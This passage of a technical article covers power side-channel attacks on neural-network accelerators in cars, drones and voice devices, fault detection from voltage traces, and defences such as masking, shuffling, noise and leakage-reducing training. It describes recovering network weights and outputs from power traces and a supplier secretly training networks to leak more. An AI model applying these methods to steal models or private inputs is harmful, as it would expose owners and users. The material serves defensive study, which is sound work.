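Recovering camera images from voltage traces in a car or drone is still a long way off because the frames are so large. An attacker who has captured a drone has little use for the method, since they can choose what its camera records. They are more likely to want the network's design, which would help them train a similar network for developing deceptive images. Attacking the start-up process, as was done with Tesla's computers, looks like a far more practical way to get the weights than taking millions of power measurements.

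A supplier of pretrained networks could also deliberately worsen the leak. Meyers trained networks so that their power use depended more strongly on their outputs, which improved recovery of those outputs by up to 33%. The attack doesn't change the accelerator, so inspecting the circuit would not reveal it.

### Detecting faults from the same traces

A fault changes which bits switch, so it changes the voltage trace. Meyers built a small detector that divides each trace into short sections, adds up the sensor values in each, and compares the sums with learned thresholds. Each section contributes to a total score. Because a single inference is often inconclusive, the detector combines the results of several consecutive inferences.

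The team tested it on three networks with 1-bit weights, two for digits and one for traffic signs, by flipping between 1% and 10% of the weights. With enough inferences, the detector found over 99% of the faults in most cases and raised no false alarms. At 30 images a second, it needed this long:

| Network | 1% of weights wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1.43 s | 0.57 s | 0.10 s |
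| Digits, convolutional | 1.00 s | 0.33 s | 0.23 s |
| Traffic signs | not in a practical time | 0.37 s | 0.17 s |

It also detected neuron outputs stuck at 0 or 1, although it had been trained only on flipped weights. Detection took 13 to 55 inferences for the fully connected network and three to five for the convolutional one. One inference was enough for the traffic-sign network, but the team used three to rule out false alarms. Stuck outputs are the more useful test for an FPGA because a configuration fault can cause them, and a checksum of the weights would not reveal that fault.

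The flipped-weight tests involved very heavy damage. In the fully connected network, corrupting 1% of the weights meant more than 3,300 wrong bits, whereas a neutron usually flips one. The results also don't suggest that the detector would notice a targeted attack like the one that ruined a ResNet-18 with 13 bit flips. It is better suited to detecting failing memory or a badly damaged circuit.

The false-alarm result also needs a longer test. The test set contained 10,000 fault-free traces, which is only five and a half minutes of operation at 30 images a second, so a detector that raised a false alarm once an hour could easily have passed.

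The detector uses about 0.1% of the FPGA's lookup tables and the four sensors use 3.9%, though Meyers says one sensor would be enough. Power use is a bigger concern for small drones. In a related experiment on a ZCU104, the sensors and detection circuit used 0.29 watts, compared with 0.93 watts for the accelerator.

That experiment used voltage traces to recognise images unlike any in the training data. The team set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of normal images. For the traffic-sign network, the detector caught all images of noise and 87% of everyday photographs, but only 41% of house numbers. It did better than the existing methods in these tests, but worse in two of the four tests with a network for everyday objects. At 30 images a second, wrongly rejecting 5% of normal images would mean more than one false alarm a second, so a car could not brake on this signal alone.

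### Masking, shuffling and noise

Masking hides a number by splitting it into random parts. To mask 5 (00000101), the chip might generate the random number 10110010 and flip the bits of 5 wherever the random number has a 1, which gives 10110111. Either part alone looks random, so the power used to process it reveals nothing about the 5. The chip works on the parts separately and combines them at the end.

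Mohammadi and colleagues list slower operation and a moderate increase in power use as the drawbacks. In measured designs, the extra circuitry can be a bigger obstacle. *BoMaNet* (2020) describes the first accelerator to mask an entire network. According to *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023), full masking of this kind takes only 3.5% more time but 5.9 times the area. Potluri and Koushanfar list a smaller design with 1.64 times the area, but it takes 1.4 times as long and uses 5.5 times the power. Splitting numbers into more than two parts gives stronger protection, but the overhead of masking grows quadratically, according to *Double Strike* (2026).

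Shuffling randomizes the order of the multiplications. The sum stays the same, but the attacker no longer knows which part of the trace belongs to which weight. The survey lists higher latency and power use as drawbacks, but the overhead can be small. *BlackJack* (2023) reports 0.56% more time and 2.46% more area for shuffling hardware in a system with a small Arm processor. Randomly reordering weight transfers, as in the defence against Deep-Dup, can add far more overhead. Shuffling increases the number of traces an attacker needs, but unlike masking, it does not remove the link between data and power use.

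The simplest defence is to add noise with extra circuits that switch at random and draw current, though this wastes energy. The noise protects inputs better than weights. Weights stay the same between runs, so an attacker can record the same calculation many times and average the traces. Averaging n traces reduces random noise by a factor of √n, so 10,000 traces cut it to a hundredth. A private remark is spoken only once, so the attacker has just one trace of it and cannot average out the noise.

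Meyers also tried training the network itself to leak less. A second network learned to predict the voltage trace from the weights and the image, and training then favoured weights for which the predicted trace varied little. The share of reconstructed digits that a classifier recognised fell from 65.75% to 22.07%, where guessing would give 10%. Much of that drop came from supplying the weights to the accelerator in a different way, which reduced the share to 38.70% on its own. The training cut the remaining share by 43%, reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point and needed no extra hardware.

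### Hiding the signal or using it

A defence that makes power use independent of the data also removes the information that the fault detector relies on. With perfect masking, a power trace would look much the same whether a weight was right or wrong. With added noise, the detector would need more inferences before it could raise an alarm. Masking can also make radiation faults more likely, because it enlarges the circuit.

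Shuffling may be easier to combine with monitoring. The detector adds up sensor values over short sections of the trace, and changing the order of the work within a section should leave its sum nearly unchanged. Leakage-reducing training might help detection, because a fault could stand out more if normal traces were all alike. Meyers tested the defence and the detectors separately, so both ideas still need to be tested.

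Sensors that a manufacturer adds for safety are also a risk, because a software flaw that exposed their readings could let an attacker recover speech or images. The raw readings should therefore never leave the detector circuit, which only has to pass on an alarm. A voice device with no safety function has little reason to include the sensors. They are easier to justify in a drone, where an undetected fault would do more harm than leaked images, provided the battery can supply the extra power.
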